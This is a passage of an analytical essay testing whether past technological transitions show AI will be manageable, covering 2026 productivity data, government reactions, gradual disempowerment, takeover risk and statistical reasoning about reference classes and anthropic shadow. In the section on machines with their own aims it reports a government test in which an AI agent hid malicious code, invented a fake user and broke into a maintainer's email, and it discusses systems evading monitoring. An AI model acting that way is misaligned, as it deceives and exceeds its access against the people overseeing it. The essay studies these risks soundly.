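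All this spending has raised output surprisingly little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a US Federal Reserve model of the economy and found that American output was only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been without the extra data centres. Most of the money went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. The rise in share prices that accompanied the building boom brought the total effect to about 0.6 per cent.

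Those figures measure only the effects of spending and higher share prices, so they would be much the same if the data centres were useless. Furman left out any gain in productivity, and he considers the signs of one "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small.

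The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks productivity gains from AI started to appear in 2025, when American productivity growth roughly doubled, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). Brynjolfsson helped develop the theory of the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology at first lowers measured productivity because firms spend time and money reorganising before they benefit. Carollo and colleagues, however, think the improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

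Furman expects the gains to grow. In an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai (Feng, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026), he estimated that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to use AI well. He thought productivity growth might rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, and dismissed the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. At 2 per cent a year, output per hour grows about sevenfold in a century. Fitting that century of growth into a decade would take about 22 per cent a year.

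MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast concerns the years after AI matches human researchers, so weak productivity figures now do not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts the present figures better, but those figures would look much the same if rapid change were a few years away. Revenue might give an earlier signal. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers are clearly adopting AI quickly, but the acceleration is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

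Ordinary jobs are messier than tests, which is one reason for the gap between benchmarks and output. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's employees do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standard expected of a colleague. The best models averaged 65 per cent. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to hand over his own job, AI failed all of the tasks. An assistant that leaves about a third of the work undone may still be useful, but someone has to find and finish that third. If scores rise quickly, the need for human checking could shrink much faster than it did with earlier technologies.

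### How quickly governments reacted

The American government's response to AI in 2026 was an unusually clear test of how fast institutions can react to the technology. That April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, an ability that could help hackers as well as defenders. The dates below come mainly from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

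| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 2 June | An executive order calls for a voluntary framework for advanced models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
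| 8 July | News breaks that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the framework but do not publish it |
| 13 October | The framework is still secret |

Some of this was fast. Masnick (2026) reports that the export controls came within days of the two models' release, and that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about the jailbreak. The American vinyl chloride limit of 1974, which was quick for a safety rule, took about nine months. Officials in 2026 also acted without waiting for a disaster. These weeks in June are evidence against the claim that governments can't move at the speed of AI.

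The government moved quickly because it used its existing export powers, which let an official sign the order without a new law or a public consultation. A permanent system takes longer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the administration could not lawfully require licences for AI models unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorised it, and that courts would block any attempt. Fixed steps like these cause asymmetric acceleration, but they exist for good reasons. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that without public rules or court review, a president could secretly favour one company or political party.

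Speed may also have made the decisions worse. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's actions an overreaction to predictable concerns. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that there was "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" because officials had dismissed the risks. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, called the ban chaotic. Khan served the rival party, but his complaint fits Robert Kennedy's point that people decide differently when they have no time. A government can get around a fixed step by hiring experts and writing rules before it needs them.

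Whether the response was quick depends on what counts as a response. Two models were withdrawn within days, and an executive order came about two months after Mythos was announced. Six months after the announcement, no rules had been made public. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which were already replacing the models that had caused the alarm.

Private companies face the same problem. Anthropic has thresholds for how much AI may speed up its research before it must take extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that view in November, nearly four months later. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed a further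 threshold, for "dramatic acceleration", which the company said it "may imminently meet".

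## Whether AI is a different kind of change

Many people who reject step 4 of the argument from history would still reject it if AI spread as slowly as electricity did and governments had forty years to adjust. They object to AI's speed, but they also think AI takes away things that people relied on to adapt to earlier technologies.

### When the machine does the thinking

After two trains collided in Massachusetts in 1841, managers worked out how to prevent another collision. The railway was new, but the managers had the same mental abilities as their grandparents. Telegraphs and punched cards later gave managers better information but left the decisions to them. AI can also make decisions, so the technology that causes a disruption may also work out how to respond to it.

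*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brain power as well. The same problem arises for government. A ministry that uses AI to draft rules, judge their effects and propose amendments may eventually employ nobody who can do these things unaided. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen through a series of small, sensible decisions that each save time or money but together leave people without the skills to take charge again.

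There is some evidence that people lose skills this way. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared only the months before and after, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment in which most people who had written essays with a language model could not quote from them afterwards. When they later had to write unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the model. Kallel and El Louadi call this weak evidence because the experiment was small and short.

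Machines replaced some human judgement long before language models. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet switched off over the Atlantic when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Regulators and airlines then added more manual flying to pilots' training. So institutions can protect a skill they know they need. But airlines know what good flying looks like and pilots can practise it in a simulator, while there is no simulator for judging whether a new technology is harming a society.

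The best reply is that AI can also help institutions adapt. American federal law is too long for a person to read, but an AI system could search it for conflicts in an afternoon. AI forecasters already match professionals on short-range questions, at far lower cost. The researcher Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He writes that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to AI systems could be a grave mistake if those systems were reliably aligned with what people want.

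Suppose an official misses 20 per cent of the serious mistakes in new rules, and an AI system misses 10 per cent. If the two check independently, 2 per cent of the mistakes get past both. If the official stops checking and accepts the system's results, 10 per cent get through, which is five times as many as when both check but half as many as when the official checks alone.

Replacing human judgement can therefore leave a government better informed while the system works as intended. The danger is that nobody would notice if the system got worse. A ministry could guard against this by keeping some staff who work without AI and comparing their answers with the system's. But those staff would look like an unnecessary expense in any year when nothing went wrong.

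### Why states and firms served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. People influence states and firms openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because states and firms have never been able to function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both, roughly as follows:

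1. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms have needed workers and customers. This gave both a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than human labour, organisations that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
3. States then draw their revenue from automated production, and their police and armies need fewer people who might refuse an order.
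4. States and firms have less reason to serve people, who have less power to object. Losses in one area also cause losses in another, for instance when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence legislation.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, so workers who lost one kind of leverage could often gain another. The argument that AI is a different kind of change depends on AI being able to take over nearly all tasks, which it cannot do yet.

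Some historical evidence supports the first step. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers needed money and men for war, and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. Representative institutions grew partly out of those bargains. Britain extended the vote to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918, near the end of a war that had required millions of soldiers and munitions workers. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's coauthors, told Rob Wiblin in a podcast interview that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that being needed limits how bad life can get.

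Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments more authoritarian. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Rentier states also differ in how much their citizens benefit. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and charges them no income tax, while most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor as the president's family grew rich. All these governments still need human soldiers and officials, so these cases test only part of the theory.

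A more serious difficulty is that states and employers have often treated people terribly while depending on them, as plantation owners did with slaves. After the Black Death, a shortage of workers raised wages in western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later bound their peasants to the land. Labour gives people power only if they can withhold it. Automation would therefore take away the power to strike, which mattered a great deal, but people would still have whatever power they get from votes, law and property.

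### Votes, law and ownership

Davidson's main objection is that AI systems own nothing by default, so if they did all the work, all the income would go to the people who owned them. If the systems did earn wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left. He concludes that some people would stay very rich and powerful, and that the real danger is concentration of power among them.

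In the United States, the richest tenth of households own about two-thirds of all household wealth, and the poorer half own about 2.5 per cent. If wages disappeared and income were distributed as wealth is now, the poorer half would receive about 2.5 per cent of all income. A 30 per cent tax on all income, shared out equally, would raise that to nearly 17 per cent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents liable, makes the general point that the returns from automation have to go to someone and governments can redistribute them. It regards the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment as political.

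The arithmetic is easy, but somebody still has to make the government levy the tax and keep levying it. Pensioners are an encouraging example. They receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies although most no longer work, partly because so many vote. But workers also have a reason to support pensions, since most expect to draw one someday, and no democracy has had an electorate in which hardly anyone worked.

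Duvenaud doubts that voting would be enough. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, and he expects competition with other countries to stop elected governments from slowing automation, whatever they promise. He also thinks that millions of people without jobs would have so much time to protest that governments would restrict their freedom. Wiblin pointed out a tension in calling people both too powerless to protect themselves and too disruptive to tolerate. Duvenaud replied that the disruption would provoke the crackdown. That could happen, but it would be an open political fight, which the protesters might sometimes win.

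Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for an account in which, he argues, each loss of human influence leads to further losses without any resistance. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause major conflict even before the technology arrives, and thinks this could send history in many directions. He is surely right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. When English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines continued to spread. Later generations won better terms through unions and votes, and the unions were strong because factories could not run without workers.

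Ownership also has a mixed record. Duvenaud offers the English aristocracy as a warning, because it owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The example understates how well the aristocrats did. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's wealthiest people until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began, and many of them profited from coal and urban rents. Their property protected them for a long time, but they eventually lost their dominance.

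In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett observes that few people regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. But other people gained the power that aristocrats lost, and the aristocrats kept the same legal rights as everyone else. If humanity as a whole lost power to machines, there might be no comparable gain. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what people value by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but admits he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth for ever.

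Davidson thinks that a few people seizing extreme power, or disobedient AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than obedient AI leaving everyone powerless. He argues that the heads of a few governments and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers where events were leading, and that there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. He also gives the strongest argument he can against his own view. People who profit from handing over control may come to believe that doing so is right and choose AI systems that play down the risks, while those who object would use AI less and lose influence.

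Whether everyone or nearly everyone loses power makes little difference to the argument from history. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled a country and no longer needed anyone else, its institutions might work smoothly, but most of its people could not call the change well managed.

### Machines with aims of their own

Steam engines sometimes exploded, but they could not act to prevent engineers from repairing them. AI systems pursue goals, and a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended may resist correction as an obstacle to those goals.

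At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would control Earth as humans do now, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the American military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. A week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

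Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a similar warning at the lectures. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his view that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared humans supervising it to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Both men trace the problem to training, which rewards a system for high-scoring answers. The system can learn to produce these without adopting the goals of the people who score them.

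Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task, and a human maintainer was blocking it. The agent hid what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. The institute's researchers have since found that leading AI systems are generally becoming harder to oversee (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

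Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, and no past takeovers exist to check them against. The incident is firmer evidence, but of a smaller problem. The agent used deception to complete a task somebody had given it, and it had no plan to rule anyone. Still, a machine that deceives the people in its way is already unlike the machines of earlier transitions, whatever its final goal.

Societies have long experience of controlling people and organisations with aims of their own, but their record is uneven. The East India Company, a trading firm with a royal charter, conquered much of India from the 1750s. Parliament first passed a law to restrain it in 1773 and took over its territories only in 1858, after a large rebellion. British institutions regained control, but this did not help the Indians the company had already conquered.

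In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is how much it can change the world. A brilliant chess program is highly capable but has almost no power, because nobody has connected it to anything important. Humans owe their power mostly to tools, and using AI as a tool could make them more powerful too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they list familiar ways to do it, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access its task requires. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with a major one.

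The distinction is sound, and it gives institutions something practical to do. Its weakness is that a capable enough system can turn a little power into more. The agent in the British test used the internet access its testers gave it to get into an email account that nobody had given it. Good behaviour in minor roles is also less reassuring if a system can tell when people are checking. The reply is therefore strongest for systems that people can monitor well, and Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that monitoring is becoming harder.

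### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Societies have mostly learned to manage technology by making mistakes and correcting them. This works only if someone survives the mistake with the means to do better, and a mistake that permanently affected the whole world would leave no chance to try again.

Permanent change has happened before. The first farmers' descendants could not go back to hunting, and the Aztec state never returned. But other societies escaped each disaster, and some could learn from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers disempowerment permanent only if people lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way of ever regaining it.

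Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent, and people have so far been able to learn from limited accidents with them before a much larger one happened. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The public alarm that followed helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. American bombers carrying live nuclear weapons used to fly at all hours. The air force ended these flights because crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium.

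How many such lessons people get depends on how often an accident is limited. If each serious accident has a chance *r* of being beyond recovery, the average number of recoverable accidents before the first unrecoverable one is

(1 − *r*)/*r*

People can expect 99 chances to learn when *r* is 1 per cent, but only four when it is 20 per cent. The formula assumes that *r* stays fixed. Learning should reduce *r*, provided that small accidents resemble large ones, but nobody has experience of recovering from a full nuclear war.

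Learning was easier with nuclear weapons because building them takes rare materials and large factories, so only a few governments have managed it, and because a bomb cannot copy itself. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he points out that nuclear weapons would also have seemed impossible to anyone who did not know the physics. Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who advised the American president, said the atomic bomb would never go off. If AI helped someone discover such a recipe, people might have no small accidents to learn from.

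In other ways, AI is easier to learn from than bombs. Developers can run a copy of a system in isolation thousands of times, and they can withdraw a faulty version from their own computers. After the British agent's deception, the government testers paused their riskiest cyber tests. They restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered test design. About two months after reporting the incident, they were ready to resume most testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Trial and error worked in this case because the harm was limited and the institute had the authority to stop testing.

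Davidson thinks people could also correct a gradual loss of power, since they would see it happening and could ask AI for help. But people can notice a problem and still be unable to reverse it. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that livelihoods may come to depend on automated processes that nobody can easily unwind. Sweden has a small version of this problem. Few Swedes still pay with cash, and the authorities now advise households to keep some in case electronic payments fail. People can keep an old system usable, but they have to pay to maintain it before they know whether they will need it.

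### A test for differences that matter

Every transition has looked unique to the people living through it, and in some respect each one was. Writing was the first way to store words outside a human head, and the telegraph was the first way to send almost any message faster than a person could travel. People in the 1840s said the telegraph had annihilated space and time. These transitions still followed the pattern, so being unprecedented is not enough to make AI an exception.

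The size of a change is also a poor test of whether it is different in kind. ITIF doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity, which brought lighting, refrigerators and telecommunications, but even a technology that matters less overall could damage something people need in order to adapt. The pace of change is a poor test too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor go from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies, which does not follow.

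A better test is whether AI removes something that helped societies adapt to earlier changes. Anyone who claims that it does should be able to name that thing, give evidence that it helped in the past, and explain why nothing else could replace it.

| Claimed difference | What earlier adaptation relied on | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the thinking | People who could judge a problem themselves | Staff who check AI independently |
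| AI does the work | People who could withhold labour, taxes or military service | Votes, law and widely shared ownership |
| AI has its own aims | Machines that did not resist correction | Monitoring and strict limits on access |
| Mistakes are global and permanent | Survivors who could try again | Small-scale tests and agreements made in advance |

Many striking facts about AI fail this test. A society does not become worse at correcting mistakes just because a machine can write poetry or a billion people use it. The four differences in the table meet the test better, though not equally well. The case about labour has the strongest historical support, but it depends on AI being able to do nearly all work. The case about machines with their own aims has the least historical evidence, because no earlier machine had aims of its own, but tests of AI have already provided some evidence for it.

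The replacements also depend on one another. Davidson's confidence in property and honest advice depends on AI systems doing what people want, and he says he would be much more worried if they didn't. Officials who use AI to monitor AI need some way to judge the monitor, which is harder if they have stopped using their own judgement. Someone who finds each reply fairly convincing on its own should be less confident that all of them are right.

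Von Neumann's claim that the world was running out of room would have passed the test, yet people found partial replacements for room to expand, including arms treaties and the direct communications link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up only after the Cuban missile crisis. So a difference that passes the test removes a reason to expect success, but the outcome still depends on whether people build a replacement in time.

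## How much a few past transitions can show

Step 5 of the argument from history is that AI will probably be manageable. Someone who accepts the first four steps still has to estimate that probability from a handful of past cases. The usual method is to count how often similar cases turned out well. A car insurer can do this because it has data on millions of drivers. For AI, the cases are few and people disagree about which ones are similar. The count also could not include a case that went so badly that nobody survived to record it.

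### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined an Englishman called John Smith who has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, so Smith's doctor can't use them to decide whether to send him there. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but Smith also has an age, a job and a family history, and each added detail leaves fewer people to count.

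The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for a doctor, who can draw on records of many similar patients. For AI, the narrowest class is machines that can do most intellectual work. That class has at most one member, whose outcome nobody knows yet, and every wider class ignores some feature that people think matters.

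Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects other definitions of probability besides the one based on frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which past cases should shape the belief. Hájek suggests treating every probability as relative to some condition. Smith then has one chance given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his unconditional chance. This removes the apparent contradiction, but Hájek concedes that the doctor still has to choose which figure to act on.

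An insurer that makes many predictions can tell when it has grouped its drivers badly, because its predictions for some of them will keep being wrong, and it can then regroup them. The arrival of advanced AI is a single case, and Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical methods cannot solve the reference class problem for a single case, though they can reduce it through such regrouping when there are many.

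### Four classes for AI

The largest class, new technologies in general, includes hundreds of cases, nearly all of them reassuring. But most of these technologies, such as the bicycle and the zip fastener, could never have overwhelmed a government, so including them doesn't make the record more relevant.

A second class is economic transitions. Hanson wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the next one would be at least the third and perhaps the fifth, "depending on how you count". The shorter count includes only farming and industry, while the longer one adds the first animal brains and the first humans. But if the arrival of humans counts as a transition, it is hard to call that transition a success for everyone involved, since every other human species has died out.

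If two or three growth modes are enough to show that AI will be manageable, they are also enough to support Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in days or weeks. But Hanson (1998) wrote in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a jump within a century. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objects that "just two particular transitions" give no reason to expect a regular series. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, replied that we can't assume present growth will continue forever either, and that any forecast needs some model.

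AI might also be grouped with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one use while AI has thousands, that AI is harder to detect, and that private companies are developing it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers could not count on secrecy for a long lead, so they should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. Although one case can't establish a base rate, it is enough to support this lesson.

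The last class is new intelligent species, and the obvious case is our own. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, though researchers still argue about how far humans were responsible. Chimpanzees survive largely because people let them. The comparison with AI is alarming, but AI systems differ from early humans in that companies design them to be useful to people.

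In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, Manheim admits that even if past transitions are the right reference class, they are so few and so varied that a forecaster's views about what has changed could easily outweigh the base rate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose someone settles on a class anyway and finds no disasters in it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to turn a record like this into a probability. His rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians call the second assumption a uniform prior.

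For a given *p*, the chance of surviving *k* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*k* + 1). The chance of surviving *n* trials is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of surviving those and *m* more is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next *m* trials after *n* have gone well. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one disaster:

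*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Let "disaster" mean a worldwide collapse of civilisation. The answer then depends on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Trials survived (*n*) | Trials ahead (*m*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transition (farming, industry) | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| A doubling of world output since the 1750s | about 7 | 1 | 11% |
| A decade since the 1750s | 27 | 1 | 3.4% |
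| A year since the 1750s | 270 | 10 | 3.6% |
| A decade's worth of change since the 1750s, if the next decade holds a century's worth | 27 | 10 | 26% |

These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The same history gives a risk of 3.4 or 26 per cent for the next ten years, depending on whether we measure by time or by change. Switching from decades to years barely affects the result, because both measure time. Switching from time to change raises it more than sevenfold if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about a century of progress in a decade. To choose between the two figures, we need to know whether the risk comes from time passing or from things changing, and we can't learn that from the counts.

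The definition of disaster matters just as much. If *k* of the *n* trials ended badly, the rule gives a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. If disaster means the end of civilisation, *k* is 0, because no transition has caused that, and the chance is 25 per cent. If it instead means a long period of worse health for many of the people who live through the change, farming and industry both count, so *k* is 2 and the chance is 75 per cent.

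With only two cases, the estimate also depends mostly on what people believed before they looked at the history. The uniform prior implies that the first farmers had a 50 per cent chance of ending civilisation, which hardly anyone believes. Someone else might start out believing that the risk in each transition was about 1 per cent, as firmly as if they had already watched 98 transitions go well. After two more successes, their estimate would fall only to 0.98 per cent.

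Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. Assuming 5,000 years of recorded history, he got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what causes day and night. Knowing how something works can be a better guide to its future than a long record of it. It can also make a long record less reassuring, as when an engineer finds a crack in a bridge that has stood for a century.

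### One connected history

Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are independent apart from sharing the same *p*, like spins of a roulette wheel, but decades of history are not independent. The 1960s, 1970s and 1980s were not three separate tests of whether nuclear deterrence works, because the same two governments faced each other throughout, with similar weapons and many of the same habits.

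Statisticians have a standard way to adjust for this. If every pair of *n* cases has a correlation of *ρ*, the cases carry about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 27 decades provide about as much information as seven and a half independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and so would a thousand decades. As a rough approximation, putting these numbers into Laplace's rule raises the estimated risk for the next decade from 3.4 per cent to about 11 or 25 per cent, respectively. Nobody knows the true correlation, because estimating it would require several separate histories to compare.

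Farming comes closest to providing independent cases. Archaeologists think it began separately in at least five regions, including the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea. Early farmers in Mexico and China had no contact with each other, yet both regions later developed cities and states. Industry began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied British machines or hired people who knew how to build them. Counting five beginnings of farming and one of industry gives six cases instead of two, which lowers the estimated risk for the next transition from 25 to about 13 per cent.

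AI looks more like industry in this respect. Its developers read each other's papers, use similar chips and train their models in similar ways, so if one company makes a mistake, the others may well make it too. If AI goes badly in one country, other countries will be less isolated from it than early farmers on separate continents were from each other.

Each transition also changed the conditions for the next, so *p* cannot have stayed the same. Farming produced the dense populations and states that people needed to build factories. Industry produced nuclear weapons, which have existed for only the last eight of the 27 decades. Before 1945, people had no known way to destroy civilisation within a day, so the first nineteen decades are no evidence of how well people behave when they have one. Counting only the last eight decades gives a 10 per cent risk for the next decade.

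A defender of the argument from history can fairly reply that conditions also changed for the better. Governments in the 1750s had no vaccines, weather forecasts or hotlines to their rivals. These improvements may even matter more than the changes for the worse. But a defender who makes this reply is no longer counting past decades as if they were alike, and is relying instead on step 3, the claim that the ability to adapt has grown.

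### Who is left to count

If people had an even chance of going extinct in every century, anyone alive to study the past would still find an unbroken record of survival, because extinction would have left nobody to study it. This selection effect has led some researchers to conclude that our survival is very little evidence about the risks we have faced.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the effect might be. Imagine 1,000 planets with people on them. Each has a 50 per cent chance of a giant volcanic eruption over a million years, and an eruption leaves survivors only one time in ten. Five hundred planets have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, 50 still have people afterwards. If all the survivors check their geological records, only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, will find an eruption. The true chance was 50 per cent, which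 is 5.5 times as high. In general, with *P* as the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* as the chance that people survive it, the true risk exceeds the frequency that survivors find by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore thought that history can't be used to reliably estimate the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

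The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this calculation answers the wrong question. It assumes a risk of 50 per cent and works out what survivors would typically observe, but real survivors need to infer the risk from what they have observed. Their survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, since people on dangerous planets seldom last long. Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias, so survivors with a long record can use the frequency they observe as their estimate of the risk.

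For example, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. That record is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each period is one in eleven as it is if the chance is one in two. The people had a one in ten chance of surviving the eruption in either case, so their survival doesn't affect the comparison. A commenter on the forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made the same point in terms of causes. The risk of a catastrophe affects whether we exist only by affecting whether the catastrophe happens. Once we know whether it happened, our existence gives no further evidence about the risk.

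Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's rocks. She would have existed however many volcanoes erupted on Earth, so no selection effect can mislead her, and she would infer from Earth's long survival that the risk is low. A person on Earth can study the same rocks, and it would be odd if he had to reach a different conclusion just because an eruption would have killed him and not her.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made a similar case with a game of Russian roulette played with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you have reason to keep it for a second round. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in 1,000.

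Crisford found that the anthropic shadow could still exist under two special assumptions: that there are many inhabited planets, and that we should reason as if we could only have been observers at the same stage of their planet's history. The second assumption raises another reference class problem, about which observers to count ourselves among. An example with two planets, in the discussion under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives a sense of how large the remaining effect is. The chance of being on a dangerous planet was 38.5 per cent under a common theory of such reasoning and 35.7 per cent under its main rival. Both had started from 50 per cent, so survival was reassuring under either theory.

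Thomas seems right, and this helps the argument from history, because nobody can dismiss humanity's survival merely by saying that we had to survive to discuss it. But survival is evidence only about dangers people have faced. Our species has lived through about 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes, which is strong evidence that these rarely cause extinction, but it has lived with advanced AI for a few years at most. Ćirković and colleagues, who disagree with Thomas about volcanoes, also think the distant past provides little evidence about most dangers people create themselves.

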